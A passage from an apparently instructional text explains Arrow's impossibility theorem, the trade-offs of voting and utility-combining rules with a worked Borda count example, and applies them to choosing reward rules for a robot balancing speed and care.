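1. The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The group ranking is complete and transitive, so it has no cycles.
3. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
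4. The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.

Any rule that meets all four requirements has a dictator, a fixed person whose strict preferences the group always follows. Every proposed escape gives something up:

| Escape | What it gives up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | a ranking without cycles | there may be no winner |
| Points for each place in a ranking (Borda count) | dependence on only the two options compared | dropping a losing option can change the winner |
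| Majority vote when preferences have a single peak | acceptance of every combination of rankings | it fails if someone dislikes compromises |
| Combining utilities | the restriction to rankings | someone must compare utilities between people |
| Letting the owner decide | the absence of a dictator | the others have no say when the owner has a preference |

Under the Borda count, removing a losing option can change the winner, a fault that can appear with only five voters. Three voters rank the options Sprint, Brisk, Steady, and two rank them Brisk, Steady, Sprint. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, Brisk beats Sprint by 7 points to 6. If Steady is removed, Sprint beats Brisk by three votes to two.

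Most of the rules for rewards combine utilities, but they require different comparisons. A sum requires knowing whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. The max-min rule requires knowing who is worse off. The product requires only a meaningful zero for each person. Rankings don't provide any of these comparisons, and neither does measuring each person's utility separately.

The theorem also applies if the objectives, speed and care, replace the voters and each only ranks the policies. Strict priority then meets all four requirements, and the most important objective is the dictator. Strict priority was the only rule in the earlier table whose choice stayed the same under both changes of scale, because it never uses the size of a difference.

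### Why more data does not settle the choice

More runs would give the robot's owners more precise estimates of the values of Brisk (10, 5) and Steady (7, 6). The owners could agree on every figure and still choose differently, because one thinks a point of care is worth 3 points of speed and another does not. Choosing a rule also requires judgements about what matters, which a record of speeds and collisions does not contain. Max-min gives no value to a gain in the better-off objective, a threshold gives none to care above the limit, and a sum allows enough speed to compensate for any amount of damage.

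Data about people's choices do contain such judgements, but only from the people who answered and only about the options they saw. The owner who preferred Brisk to Sprint and Steady has not yet judged the style worth (24, 1). An algorithm can extend the earlier answers to that style only by assuming a rule, and the weighted sum and the product lead to opposite conclusions about it.
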